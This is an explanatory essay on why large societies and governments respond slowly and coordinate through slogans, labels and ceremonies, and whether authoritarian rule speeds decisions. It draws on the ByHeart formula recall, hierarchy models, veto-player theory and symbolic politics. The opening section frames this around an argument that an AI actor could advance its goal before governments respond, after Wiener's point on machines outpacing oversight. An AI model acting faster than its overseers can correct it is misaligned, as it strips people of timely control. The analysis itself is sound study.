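# Why large societies decide slowly and through symbols, and whether authoritarian states do better

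## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Collective decision-making is how a group chooses one course of action and carries it out. A family can do this in a minute, but in a state with millions of inhabitants the process runs through ministries, committees, legislatures and local offices whose members mostly never meet, and it ends in a law, a budget, an order or a slogan. Political scientists study how long this takes and what information the group loses in the process. Writers on automation have also taken up the subject, because a machine may act faster than the people responsible for it.

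One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) makes four claims. The first is that large societies respond slowly to problems, usually over weeks to years. The second is that they coordinate through political symbols, which are words, labels, numbers or ceremonies that stand for a complex matter and let many people act on it together. These symbols leave out much of the detail. The third is that concentrating power in a few hands removes neither the slowness nor the loss of detail. The fourth, which follows from the others, is that an AI actor could make a lot of progress toward its goal before any government responded. An AI actor is an AI system or group of systems that pursues a goal over many steps without a human approving each step.

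These claims need different kinds of support. Slowness and reliance on symbols are supposed effects of size, so they should appear in large organisations of every sort. The claim about concentrated power is a comparison between political systems, and it could be true for one kind of problem and false for another. The conclusion about AI follows only if the machine's actions take effect during the delay and no barrier, such as a law passed decades ago, is already in place.

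### Wiener's argument about speed

The worry about fast machines is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine no cleverer than its designer may still finish a task before anyone understands how it did so. Criticism of the machine, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He was disputing the assumption that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. He compared the supervisor to a driver whose senses and reflexes are so slow that the car may hit the wall before the driver brakes.

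Wiener's evidence was modest. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The more lasting part of the article concerns information. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Wiener argued that a person may likewise have full power to switch a machine off but not know in time that he should. His plainest example involves no fast thinking. A bottle factory runs for maximum output until unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

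Wiener thought the danger was greatest when a machine's action is both fast and irrevocable, a condition that later retellings can easily omit. Where people can undo the damage, late criticism still has some value. He was writing about a single operator and a single machine, but he added that trouble arises whenever two control systems with very different time scales work together, whichever is faster. This makes it natural to put a government in the operator's place, as modern arguments about AI speed do. But how slowly a government reacts, and whether some governments react sooner than others, are factual questions that we can't answer from his analogy.

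### The decision chain

A collective response has five steps, which together form the decision chain. Somebody notices a problem and reports it to people with authority, those people agree on what to do and order it, and others carry it out. The 2025 recall of ByHeart infant formula in the United States is a convenient example because public records give the date of nearly every step.

Infant botulism is a rare illness in which swallowed bacterial spores grow in a baby's intestine and release a paralysing toxin. The first illness in the outbreak as investigators originally defined it began on 9 August 2025, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's running record, *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025).

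| Step | What happened | Date in 2025 | Days after first illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | California health officials see that three sick newborns drank the same brand | late October | about 80 |
| Report | They contact the two federal agencies responsible | 5 November | 88 |
| Agree | The agencies name the formula as the common exposure and decide to mobilise | 7 November | 90 |
| Order | ByHeart recalls two lots, then all its formula | 8 and 11 November | 91 and 94 |
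| Carry out | The FDA sends warning letters to four retail chains that had kept selling it | 12 December | 125 |

Noticing the outbreak took longest, because cases of infant botulism normally turn up one at a time and far apart, and no single hospital could connect them. Doctors across the country treated 84 infants for it between 1 August and 10 November, and most of those infants had never had ByHeart formula. *Multistate Infant Botulism Outbreak Associated with Powdered Infant Formula* (Chung, Barash and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at a California health department programme found the pattern. The programme supplies the antibody treatment for the whole country, and its staff ask what each patient has eaten. They noticed that ByHeart kept appearing in patients' histories, though it made up only about 1% of formula sales by the FDA's estimate. They also noticed that laboratories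 in Pennsylvania and Rhode Island had confirmed toxin type A, which is rare east of the Mississippi.

Even a routine investigation takes weeks at this stage. *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives three to four weeks as the usual time between an illness and its official link to an outbreak. In its worked example, a person eats contaminated food on day 1, falls ill on day 3 and sees a doctor on day 5. A laboratory identifies the germ by day 9. Shipping the sample to a public laboratory can take another week and genetic sequencing two to ten days, so federal scientists match the case to others on day 23. Most of that time goes to transport and laboratory work, so a change of political system would not shorten it, though more laboratories might.

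The last step, getting the formula off shelves, also went badly. The FDA held a call with Target on 19 November about the failing recall, and inspectors found the formula on sale in Target stores across 20 states (Food Safety News, *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula*, 2025). Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons also kept selling it for days or weeks (CBS News, *FDA warns 4 major retailers about failure to quickly stop sales*). The FDA's update of 23 January 2026 still mentioned reports of recalled cans on shelves.

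Agreement, by contrast, was quick. The full recall came only six days after the California officials' call. A ruler who needs nobody's consent saves time mainly at the agreement stage, and here could have saved less than a week out of three months. The recall is a favourable case, however, because only one small company was involved and it agreed to act. Where a response needs a new law and organised interests oppose it, agreement can take far longer than noticing the problem.

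### Response time, output and quality

Response time is the time from the first available signal of a problem to when a response takes effect. Anyone measuring it must choose which events mark the start and the end. The response time was 94 days if counted from the illness of 9 August to the full recall. But investigators who searched older records found ten more children who had consumed ByHeart products and fallen ill between December 2023 and July 2025 (Healthbeat, *ByHeart baby formula recall*, 2025). Counting from the earliest of these illnesses makes the response time almost two years.

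The California programme had received fewer than five such reports in 2023 and 2024 combined. Even as more came in during 2025, the toxin types matched the usual regional pattern, so Chung and colleagues say that nobody suspected a common source. A competent official could hardly have told the signal in the files from chance, and counting the delay from a signal that is clear only in hindsight makes any government look slow. A fair comparison between countries therefore has to start the clock at the same kind of event each time, such as the first cluster that local doctors reported, and it has to say whether the clock stops when the order is given or when it is carried out.

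Response time also differs from the number of decisions a state makes in a year. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws a year and each takes five years to prepare. Its output is high but its response time is long, just as a factory can ship a car every minute even though each car takes days to build. Hiring more drafters might raise output to 150 laws a year without shortening the five years. Counts of laws or decrees are easy to collect, but they are a poor measure of how soon a state can meet a new danger.

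A fast decision is not necessarily a good one, either. ByHeart saved time by issuing its first recall before laboratory results were final, but that recall covered only two lots. An unopened can that Arizona officials collected from a different batch later tested positive. The company widened the recall within three days, so the error was short-lived, and a regulator who waited for certainty would have left far more formula on sale. Large groups can also make better decisions by taking more time. AI Impacts notes in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* that members of a group can catch one another's mistakes, and that the average of many estimates is usually more accurate than any individual's because random errors cancel out. Collecting those estimates takes longer than asking one person.

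### Party, military and personalist rule

An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz classify roughly 40% of the world's countries as authoritarian and warn against theories that treat them all alike. Saudi Arabia, China and the Argentine officers who governed from 1976 to 1983, for example, made policy in quite different ways.

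To sort such states, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, ask who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. Their data cover 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010, including monarchies and mixed forms. Three types matter most for the speed of decisions:

- Under party rule a ruling party holds these powers and can at times restrain its own leader. China under the Communist Party has kept one such regime through several leaders.
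- Under military rule an officer governs, but other officers can constrain him, since they command armed men and could depose him.
- Under personalist rule one leader, civilian or military, makes the main decisions on policy and appointments. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi is an example.

Whether a ruler wears a uniform is a poor guide to the difference between the last two. Geddes and colleagues look instead at evidence of the ruler's power over fellow officers, such as whether the ruler has had any of them jailed or killed. Researchers still disagree about particular cases. *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately*, published in The Loop, compares how six datasets treat South Korea and finds that some class it as a democracy in 1960 and others as an autocracy. Results that depend on a few such borderline years therefore deserve little weight.

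The types differ in how many veto players they contain, meaning people or bodies whose consent is needed to change the status quo. A personalist ruler may face almost none, while a general who governs with a junta has to consult it. But even a leader who can decide alone may wait a long time for others to carry out the decision. Geddes and colleagues observe that military rulers can usually count on obedience from soldiers but not from civilians. In parties that grew up through competitive elections before turning authoritarian, activists who joined for jobs and benefits may ignore an order or bend it to suit local officials.

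Evidence about economic growth gives another reason to keep the types apart. Blattman and Gehlbach compared growth using eight series of national income and eight ways of coding autocracy. In the comparisons where autocracies did worse than democracies, the shortfall was mostly in personalist regimes, while dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. This finding concerns the results of decisions rather than their speed, and a personalist ruler may well decide sooner than a party committee but choose worse.

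### The efficiency hypothesis and the information hypothesis

In *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017) present two opposing hypotheses about whether authoritarian states adjust better and explain the reasoning behind each.

The efficiency hypothesis is that authoritarian states adjust more smoothly because fewer actors can block a decision. A democratic government may recognise a problem but fail to win over a legislature, a court or a coalition partner. An autocrat whose advisers recognise the same problem can move money at once, while the necessary correction is still small. Research on democracies gives this some support, since those with more centralised institutions tend to have steadier policy. Autocrats can also seek information. The Kremlin relies heavily on opinion polls, and some authoritarian rulers set up legislatures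 partly to learn what people want. If they learn enough this way, they would know about problems and be free to act on them.

According to the information hypothesis, democracies adjust more smoothly because bad news reaches their leaders sooner. Newspapers, opposition parties and civic groups have reasons to publicise failures, and leaders have reason to listen because voters can dismiss them. Authoritarian governments censor some of these sources, and frightened citizens hide their real opinions from the rest, including pollsters. Voting also takes far less effort and risk than revolt, so a problem has to grow much larger to threaten an autocrat than an elected politician. Baumgartner and colleagues add that veto players are a source of information. For example, a coalition partner may hold up a bill because it would harm people the minister has no contact with.

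The hypotheses concern different parts of the decision chain, so they conflict less than they seem to. Efficiency speeds up the steps from agreement to order, and better information speeds up noticing and reporting. Both effects can occur in the same country. The two sides disagree about which is larger, and the answer may vary with the problem. For example, everyone can see an earthquake, so free newspapers add little to the first warning, but an official can hide a new disease or a failing harvest for months.

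Public budgets and dated case histories can both test the two hypotheses. When governments ignore problems and then have to catch up, their spending changes little for long periods and then shifts suddenly and sharply, a pattern called punctuated change. The efficiency hypothesis predicts fewer of these jumps under authoritarian rule, and the information hypothesis predicts more. Baumgartner and colleagues compared freer and less free periods in four countries and found modest differences in favour of the information hypothesis. Case histories are also needed because budgets can show how smoothly a government adjusts without showing how quickly. A government that reacts to everything two years late, in small steps, will have a smooth budget, while one that triples its disaster fund the week after an earthquake will show a jump. Case histories would support the efficiency hypothesis if authoritarian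 governments learned of problems about as early as democracies and then acted sooner. They would support the information hypothesis if people lower down repeatedly knew of a danger well before the leadership did, or if leaders knew but were under little pressure to act.

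## Why decisions slow down as organisations grow

Economists and political scientists have described five reasons why larger organisations decide more slowly. Messages pass through more levels, staff have more reports to combine, more information is lost along the way, more issues compete for the attention of the people at the top, and more people may have the power to block a decision. The calculations that follow use round numbers to illustrate how each cause works and don't measure any real government.

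### Layers of management

One person can supervise only so many others, so a growing organisation has to add levels. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates. The person at the top directs ten people, who direct 100, who direct 1,000, and the sixth level down has a million people. If a message waits one day at each level, a warning from the bottom takes six days to reach the top, and the order takes another six to come back down. The total delay is 12 days, plus any time spent deciding what to do.

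This delay grows much more slowly than the organisation. An organisation of 1,000 people needs three levels and loses six days, so growing a thousandfold only doubles the wait. The time lost at each level matters more than size. If a message sits for a week at every level, the round trip takes 12 weeks. Giving each manager 32 subordinates would cut the six levels to four, but each manager would then have three times as many people to listen to.

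Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used online résumés to estimate the number of layers in more than 3,100 US public companies. They inferred which jobs ranked higher from people's moves between jobs. The average company had ten layers. These layers are ranks of jobs, so a message need not pass through every one. Ewens and Giroud did not measure how long decisions took. Companies with more layers had higher overheads but were also more profitable, which fits the theory that extra managers solve problems the workers below them cannot.

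Pharmaceutical firms added layers of management after COVID-19 raised demand for their products, and firms that adopted AI removed some. In one version of a model by the economist Patacconi, greater urgency favours a flatter hierarchy with more subordinates per manager.

### Combining many reports

A decision often requires combining many reports, which takes longer than passing on a single message. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. It measured delay from when the organisation receives information to when it implements its decision, so the period it measured may start much later than response time does.

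Suppose P people must combine N reports into one result, such as a total or the best of N projects. Each person needs one step to read an item and combine it with what they have so far. Sending a result takes no time, as Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, explains, but the recipient needs a step to read it. The readers first divide the reports equally, which takes N/P steps. Half of them then hand their results to the other half, who need one step to combine them. Half of the remaining readers do the same, and so on until one person holds the final result. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give Radner's least delay as

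N/P + log₂ P steps,

where log₂ P is the number of times P can be halved before it reaches 1. With 16 reports and four readers, for example, reading takes four steps and combining takes two, so the group finishes in six steps and one person would need 16. The formula assumes that P is a power of two. For other numbers of readers, rounding the logarithm up to a whole step gives the figures below.

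The table shows this calculation for 10,000 reports, assuming ten minutes per step and an eight-hour working day. The last column uses Schulte and Grüner's formula for an organisation in which everyone reports directly to one boss.

| People | Fastest arrangement | Everyone reports to one boss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 steps (208 days) | not applicable |
| 100 | 107 steps (just over 2 days) | about 200 steps (4 days) |
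| 5,000 | 15 steps (2.5 hours) | about 5,000 steps (104 days) |

When an organisation grows from 100 people to 5,000, the fastest arrangement becomes seven times quicker, but the one-boss arrangement becomes about 25 times slower because the boss alone has to read every subordinate's result. A ruler who wants to hear from everyone in person would face the same problem.

Adding still more readers would not help. Each reader needs at least two reports to combine, so Cukrowski puts the useful maximum at N/2, which is 5,000 here. The last steps have to happen one after another, so sharing the work shortens the delay but cannot remove it, as Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001) stress in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*.

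Even so, the minimum is low. By the same formula, half a million readers could combine a million reports in 21 steps, only six more than for 10,000 reports. Combining reports therefore can't explain why some governments take years. Radner's result covers only tasks such as adding up or finding a maximum, where the order of grouping doesn't change the answer, so it doesn't apply to ministers who disagree about what makes a project good. The fastest arrangement also requires some managers to have direct subordinates at several different ranks. AT&T called this "skip-level reporting", but Cukrowski quotes Radner as saying that it did not seem widespread.

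Collecting more reports can make a decision worse, because the situation changes while staff combine them. Meagher and colleagues study this trade-off for a firm that forecasts a changing quantity from imperfect observations. More observations reduce the measurement error, but each day of delay adds error because the quantity keeps changing. Suppose, for illustration, that one observation has an average squared error of 100, each day of delay adds 1, and combining n observations takes log₂ n days. The total error is smallest with 64 observations and a delay of six days. If each day adds 10 instead, the best choice is eight observations and three days. Under these assumptions, an organisation facing a fast-changing danger does better to decide on less evidence.

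### What gets lost on the way up

Three writers of the 1960s argued that small losses at each level of a hierarchy add up to large ones. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy*, described officials who select and slant what they pass on, partly to suit themselves. Oliver Williamson included a loss of control at each level in a model of how large a firm can profitably grow. If each of six levels passes on 90% of what it receives, for example, about 53% of a report's content reaches the top. Orders passed down through the same levels would lose content too.

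Plans can fail in the same way, as Alex Komoroske, then head of strategy at the payments company Stripe, argued in a slide deck that Rao discusses in *Coordination Headwinds*. If a project needs 20 things to go right and each has a 95% chance, the project has only a 36% chance of success. Rao, a management consultant, says he has seen such problems overwhelm groups of 10 to 15 people, but he bases this on experience and gives no data.

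Distortion also slows decisions. A leader who receives a softened warning may see no reason to act until a worse one arrives. He may instead send questions back down, which takes another 12 days in the six-level example.

The 53% figure should not be taken too literally. Some loss is useful, because a health minister may need only the total of 10,000 case counts. The figure also depends on each level removing a tenth of whatever reaches it. In practice, the first official might cut the one embarrassing paragraph and everyone above might pass on the rest intact, so 95% of the words arrive without the part that mattered. Downs also described remedies. Leaders can use several overlapping channels, allow for a subordinate's known bias, or bypass the levels in between.

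More levels can even improve a decision when the errors are honest. Schulte and Grüner consider managers who all want the best project but sometimes pick the worse of two by mistake. With 16 projects and a 5% chance of error in each comparison, their formula gives one manager working through the list a 67% chance of ending up with the best project. Eight managers in Radner's arrangement have an 81% chance, because no project has to win more than four comparisons to be chosen, while the first project on the lone manager's list has to win 15. The 1960s writers worried instead about subordinates who have their own reasons to mislead.

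### The attention bottleneck

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. A government can hire more analysts, but it can't add hours to the day of its president or cabinet. Top decision-makers can consider only a few matters at one time, a limit known as the attention bottleneck.

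Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006), in *Are Political Systems Poised between the “Order” of Friction and the “Chaos” of Urgency?*, apply the idea to governments. They describe how a sense of urgency draws collective attention to very few issues. In their simulation, a government responds fully only to signals above a threshold. Weaker signals get a partial response or none, and the unmet need builds up until it crosses the threshold. A problem that grows slowly can therefore wait a long time while officials deal with more urgent ones. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from public budgets.

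Files take much longer to complete as the official handling them gets busier. Suppose files arrive at random and one official handles them in order, taking an hour on average but much longer for some. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a file's arrival to its completion is the average handling time divided by the fraction of the official's time that is free. If the official is busy 50% of the time, a file takes two hours on average. At 95% it takes 20 hours, ten times as long, although the official is doing less than twice as much work. At 99% it takes 100 hours.

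Centralising decisions increases a leader's workload surprisingly quickly. Suppose a leader and ten ministers each have enough work to fill half their time. If the ministers must then send 9% of their files to the leader for a decision, and each takes as long to handle as the leader's other files, the leader's workload rises from 50% to 95% of a working day. Files now spend ten times as long on the leader's desk, while the ministers have time to spare. Stalin's workload provides a historical test of this arithmetic.

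Leaders can deal with urgent files first, but this delays ordinary files and works only if somebody recognises which files are urgent. A report of a few odd pneumonia cases may look routine when it arrives.

### Vetoes

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard theory of this subject in his book *Veto Players*. The more veto players there are and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes to the status quo they will all accept.

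Suppose disease-control policy is rated from 0 (no protection) to 100 (the strictest), and current policy is at 50. Each player prefers the policy closest to their ideal. A president whose ideal is 80 would accept anything from 50 to 100. If a legislature with an ideal of 60 must also agree, it rejects anything above 70, since 70 is as far from its ideal as 50 is. The two can still agree on any policy between 50 and 70. But if a coalition partner with an ideal of 40 also has a veto, nothing can change, because this partner rejects every increase and the other two reject every cut.

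The players' positions matter more than their number. If a court with an ideal of 65, between the legislature and the president, also gets a veto, the range they can agree on is still 50 to 70. Tsebelis, too, noted that a new veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones doesn't reduce the possible changes.

The same example suggests why vetoes obstruct slow reforms more than responses to emergencies. Suppose a new disease makes existing rules so inadequate that they now provide protection of only 10. The coalition partner and everyone else would then accept anything up to 70, so the deadlock ends. The players may still bargain over where to settle. Tsebelis's theory predicts which changes are possible but not how long that bargaining takes, so it explains delay best when people have to wait for an election or a crisis to change somebody's position.

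### What concentrated power changes

Concentrated power reliably weakens only one of the five causes, the veto. If the president in the example could decide alone, policy would move to 80 at once. The efficiency hypothesis relies on this advantage.

A dictator needs about as many levels to direct a million people as an elected president does, and the reports take as long to combine. But distortion can be worse under a dictator, because an official who could lose a job or go to prison for bringing bad news has a strong reason to soften it. If fear lowers the share of content that each level keeps from 90% to 80%, six levels keep 26% instead of 53%. A suspicious ruler can send inspectors or have a second agency check on the first, but this gives an already overloaded ruler more reports to read.

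Concentrated power can also narrow the attention bottleneck, as in the example of the ten ministers, but a ruler who could decide everything may still leave most matters to others. Party rule makes delegation easier when committees and ministries have settled areas of responsibility. A personalist ruler who fears that a capable minister could become a rival has less reason to hand over real authority. The number of people who can block a decision is therefore separate from the number of matters that reach the top, and a state can do well on one and badly on the other.

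### Matters that need no joint decision

Large systems still do many things quickly. Hospitals admit patients and shops reorder flour without anyone asking the head of government. Parallel work lets many people handle parts of a task at once, delegation lets local offices decide for themselves, and markets let buyers and sellers act without a common plan.

Delegation can help even when local officials are no cleverer than central ones, because they can act on newer data. Van Zandt's *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (1994) compares two ways of dividing a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. With 1,024 shops, a central office that collects every shop's figures and sets every allocation acts on data 14 periods old. If the shops are grouped into 32 divisions of 32, and each division allocates its own share, the data are only nine periods old, and the extra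 offices add about 4% to the total calculation. His *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* confirms that delegation can be worthwhile because of delay alone, even when communication imposes no burden.

Delegation speeds up local decisions but slows the joint one. In the same example, the centre still has to divide the resource among the 32 divisions, and it now acts on data 18 periods old instead of 14.

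Markets avoid much of this problem. Jones and colleagues point out that traders face few formal obstacles to making a deal, while political actors must get the agreement required under collective rules. But markets and local offices handle some problems badly. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, notes that central systems may cope better with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay, and with externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction. An epidemic involves both, since a town's decision to close its schools or keep them open also affects the risk to neighbouring towns.

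*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) lists two informational advantages of size: a large organisation can spread different risks, and its parts can share information and costs. It also lists one disadvantage, which is that delay leaves a large organisation with older information. A large society may therefore have good reasons to accept slower joint decisions, and this slowness need not affect everything it does.

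### Whether past societies hit a limit on growth

If size strains a society's ability to handle information, past societies should have had trouble growing until they improved that ability. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) looks for this pattern in Seshat, a databank of past societies coded century by century. The sample covers 285 societies in 30 regions, from Neolithic villages to empires. The data include measures of scale, such as population and territory, and of information processing, such as writing, texts and money.

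Peter Turchin and colleagues had earlier found in the same data that all these measures tend to rise together, and that one combined score captured 77% of the variation. Shin and colleagues added a second score, which accounts for only 6% but shows whether information processing is ahead of scale or behind it. On average, this score fell as societies first grew mainly in size, rose as they improved their writing, records and money, and fell as they grew in size again. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold.

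Shin and colleagues use Japan's Kansai region as an example. Around AD 400 its rulers were trying to make communication more regular as their interests spread to Korea. By 600 the region had a national treasury, a Chinese-style script and a formal law code, and its dominant clan controlled a considerably larger area. Shin and colleagues presume that the new tools helped the clan expand, but the two developments overlapped, so the dates alone don't show which caused which.

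The Americas fit the pattern less well. Most American societies in the sample never reached the first threshold. The Inca domain around Cuzco passed both, yet its information processing scored very low for its size. The Incas kept records on knotted cords called quipu and had no writing, so writing can't have been a strict requirement for a large empire. Shin and colleagues suggest that poor information processing may have kept American societies small. Alternatively, these societies may have stayed small for other reasons, above all a lack of animals that could carry people or heavy loads, and so never came under much pressure to develop writing.

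The evidence is only suggestive. Shin and colleagues read their main results off plots, call the database "still quite small" and describe the thresholds as porous. Their sample also omits the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan. Other studies provide only limited confirmation because so many use the same database, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative and theoretical work on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used it. The data also record which tools a society had, usually at intervals of a century, so they cannot show how many days or months its rulers took to respond to a threat.

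## Why large groups decide through slogans, labels and ceremonies

A group's size limits how detailed its decisions can be, as well as how quickly it can make them. If 50 million adults each read a 20-minute explanation of a government policy, they would spend almost 17 million hours on it, or about 8,300 years of full-time work. Most will read only the headline, and the government can't tell what the others will remember.

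In an online essay, *You Get About Five Words*, Raymond Arnold roughly estimates how much a person can communicate to groups of different sizes. Someone who talks to one colleague for three hours every workday can get across about 4.3 million words in a year. Arnold's estimate falls to about 200,000 words, the length of a few books, for ten people, to a single blog post for 1,000, and to "about five words" for thousands. He argues that shared detail shrinks as groups grow, but his numbers, all of which he calls "made up and/or sketchily sourced", don't measure how fast.

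Some very large groups share long texts. Jewish congregations read the whole Torah aloud every year, about 80,000 words in Hebrew, with the support of schools, weekly meetings and centuries of habit. A government facing a new problem has none of these for its new message.

Short phrases can also direct complicated actions when listeners already know the details. When hospital staff hear "code blue", they fetch equipment and begin a rehearsed procedure for a patient whose heart has stopped. A visitor would learn only that something is wrong.

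### Phrases that unite people who disagree

The journalist Walter Lippmann explained in *Public Opinion* (1922) why politicians often prefer vague words. Factions that would quarrel over a specific programme can all support "Americanism" or "Justice", because each connects the word with its own aims. Once united behind it, they feel pressure to conform and pay less attention to the measures carried out in its name.

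Lippmann had helped prepare the Fourteen Points, President Wilson's 1918 statement of American war aims. In one point, Wilson said that the wrong Prussia did to France in 1871 over Alsace-Lorraine should be "righted". According to Lippmann, the drafters chose this word because it promised France satisfaction without plainly promising annexation. They specified 1871 because some French officials also wanted the Saar, which France had not lost that year. Few supporters noticed such details. Supporters could agree on the document in 1918 and leave the quarrel over borders to the 1919 peace conference. A vague phrase can therefore make the agreement step of the decision chain look quick by moving the disagreement to a later step.

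The political scientist Murray Edelman argued more harshly in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that much American business regulation reassured the public while organised companies kept most of what they wanted. Politicians announced antitrust laws with great publicity, for example, but officials enforced them weakly. People who thought the law protected them stopped demanding more. If Edelman is right, a symbolic response can delay a real one. But he chose his cases to illustrate a theory, and some laws with grand names do change what companies do. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to large cuts in pollution.

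### Ceremonies and common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies create common knowledge and that people need it when each wants to act only if others will.

Suppose a protest succeeds only if enough people come. A woman who joins gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails. She should go only if she thinks the chance of success is above 75%, the point at which her expected gain and loss are equal (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). A leaflet under her door tells her the time and place, but she doesn't know whether her neighbours read theirs. Even if they did, they may doubt that she read hers. An announcement in a crowded square removes these doubts because the listeners can see each other listening.

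Chwe used the same reasoning to explain why ceremonies are so repetitive. Repetition adds no new content, but it assures each person that the others can't have missed the message. He also found that on American television, makers of products that people buy partly because others do, such as computers, tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and paid more per viewer to do so. This is consistent with his theory but doesn't prove it, because advertisers may have other reasons to favour popular programmes.

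Because large groups need common knowledge, leaders have a reason to keep a message simple even when they have time to say more. A government that sends each region its own detailed instructions may inform people better, but people in one region won't know what those in other regions have heard.

### Categories that officials can count

Officials also simplify the information they collect. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments introduced standard measures, land registers and permanent surnames to make societies easier to tax and administer. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from a printed catalogue.

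In Scott's best-known case, German foresters began in the late eighteenth century to value woods mainly by the timber they would yield. They cleared mixed forest and planted rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did worse because the foresters had removed plants and animals that kept the soil healthy. The category "timber" did not include these plants and animals, and the foresters had remade the forest to fit it.

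Elected governments simplify too, and free newspapers and elections don't always prevent the mistakes that result. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes prices, election results and gross domestic product as summaries that lose information but remain useful. Its example of the danger is central banks before 2008, which followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building up.

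### An experiment on group size and shared labels

*Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) tested whether group size affects the labels people settle on. The study assigned 1,480 people in the United States to pairs or to groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50. Participants named shapes from a series of 1,500 in which each shape differed slightly from the next, so the series had no natural boundaries.

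In each round, the software paired members of a group at random. One partner saw three shapes, one of them highlighted, and typed a label of at most six characters. The other saw the same shapes in a different order and had to pick the highlighted one. Both earned ten cents for a right choice and lost one cent for a wrong one. A game lasted an hour and had at least 100 rounds.

Participants invented nearly 5,000 labels. Separate pairs had 6% of their final labels in common, but separate groups of 50 had 50% in common. Two groups with three labels each would score 50% if two labels matched, because they would share two of the four different labels they used.

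Guilbeault and colleagues explain the result by how often people think of each label. Many participants independently thought of "crab" or "bunny". In a large group, enough people introduced these labels for them to spread, while a pair could easily settle on a rare one. A label's popularity mattered more than how well it described the shape. In six further games with 24 people, 37% of each group were the researchers' accomplices, who wrote "sumo" for shapes that others tended to call "crab", and every group adopted "sumo".

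The experiment supports the idea that large groups adopt whichever label is already common, or whichever one a determined minority keeps using. It can't show that larger groups use vaguer or shorter labels, because the six-character limit applied to everyone. The participants also had no stake in which label won, and any two members of a group could meet, whereas most people in a real society never do. *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) reviews simulations in which agents separated by many links in a network understood each other less well, especially in larger populations.

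Another simulation suggests why large groups might keep their vocabulary small. In *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, doubling the population roughly doubled the time agents needed to agree on signals, and doubling the number of meanings and signals roughly quadrupled it. If both patterns held in general, a group that grew a hundredfold would have to cut its vocabulary to a tenth to agree in the same time. But the researchers make no strong claim about these patterns, and an earlier simulation found that population size mattered much less.

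Larger groups may benefit by developing symbols that strangers understand more easily. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), artificial agents from larger groups drew sketches that unfamiliar agents understood better. But *Synchronising institutions and value systems* warns against generalising between studies of drawings, words and opinions, and none of these studies involved a government.

### Official phrases under authoritarian rule

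A ruler who needs nobody's consent still has to tell millions of people what to do. The Chinese Communist Party, which has about 100 million members, does much of this through fixed phrases called *tifa*, or "formulations". Propaganda offices tell officials and editors which wordings to use and which to avoid, and a small change of wording can signal a change of policy. Michael Schoenhals, a historian of China, described the system in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992). He quotes Mao Zedong's claim that one correct formulation could make the whole nation flourish and one incorrect one could ruin it.

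Fixed wording reduces the content lost as a message passes between levels of government, because officials at every level can copy a phrase exactly. But a county official who copies the phrase may still not know how to apply it. Fixed wording probably also makes bad news harder to report, because an official whose problem fits none of the approved phrases has no safe way to describe it.

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues in *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016) that Beijing deliberately varies how clear its directives are. Some state clearly what local officials may or must not do, while others are vague so that officials will experiment. China's return to family farming followed a similar course. In September 1980 the leadership allowed households in poor and remote areas to farm under individual contracts, but did not approve this nationwide. Many other places tried it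 too, and in January 1982 the leadership accepted the contracts as socialist in a central document. Vague wording let the trials begin before the leaders agreed, but officials who fear punishment for guessing wrong may wait instead.

Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) describes a different use of symbols in Syria under Hafez al-Assad. Official praise included claims that few Syrians believed, such as that Assad was the country's "premier pharmacist", but people behaved as if they revered him. Wedeen argued that the absurdity helped him, because each person who repeated an obvious falsehood showed the others how much obedience Assad could demand. In Chwe's terms, Assad's parades made obedience common knowledge while real opinions stayed hidden.

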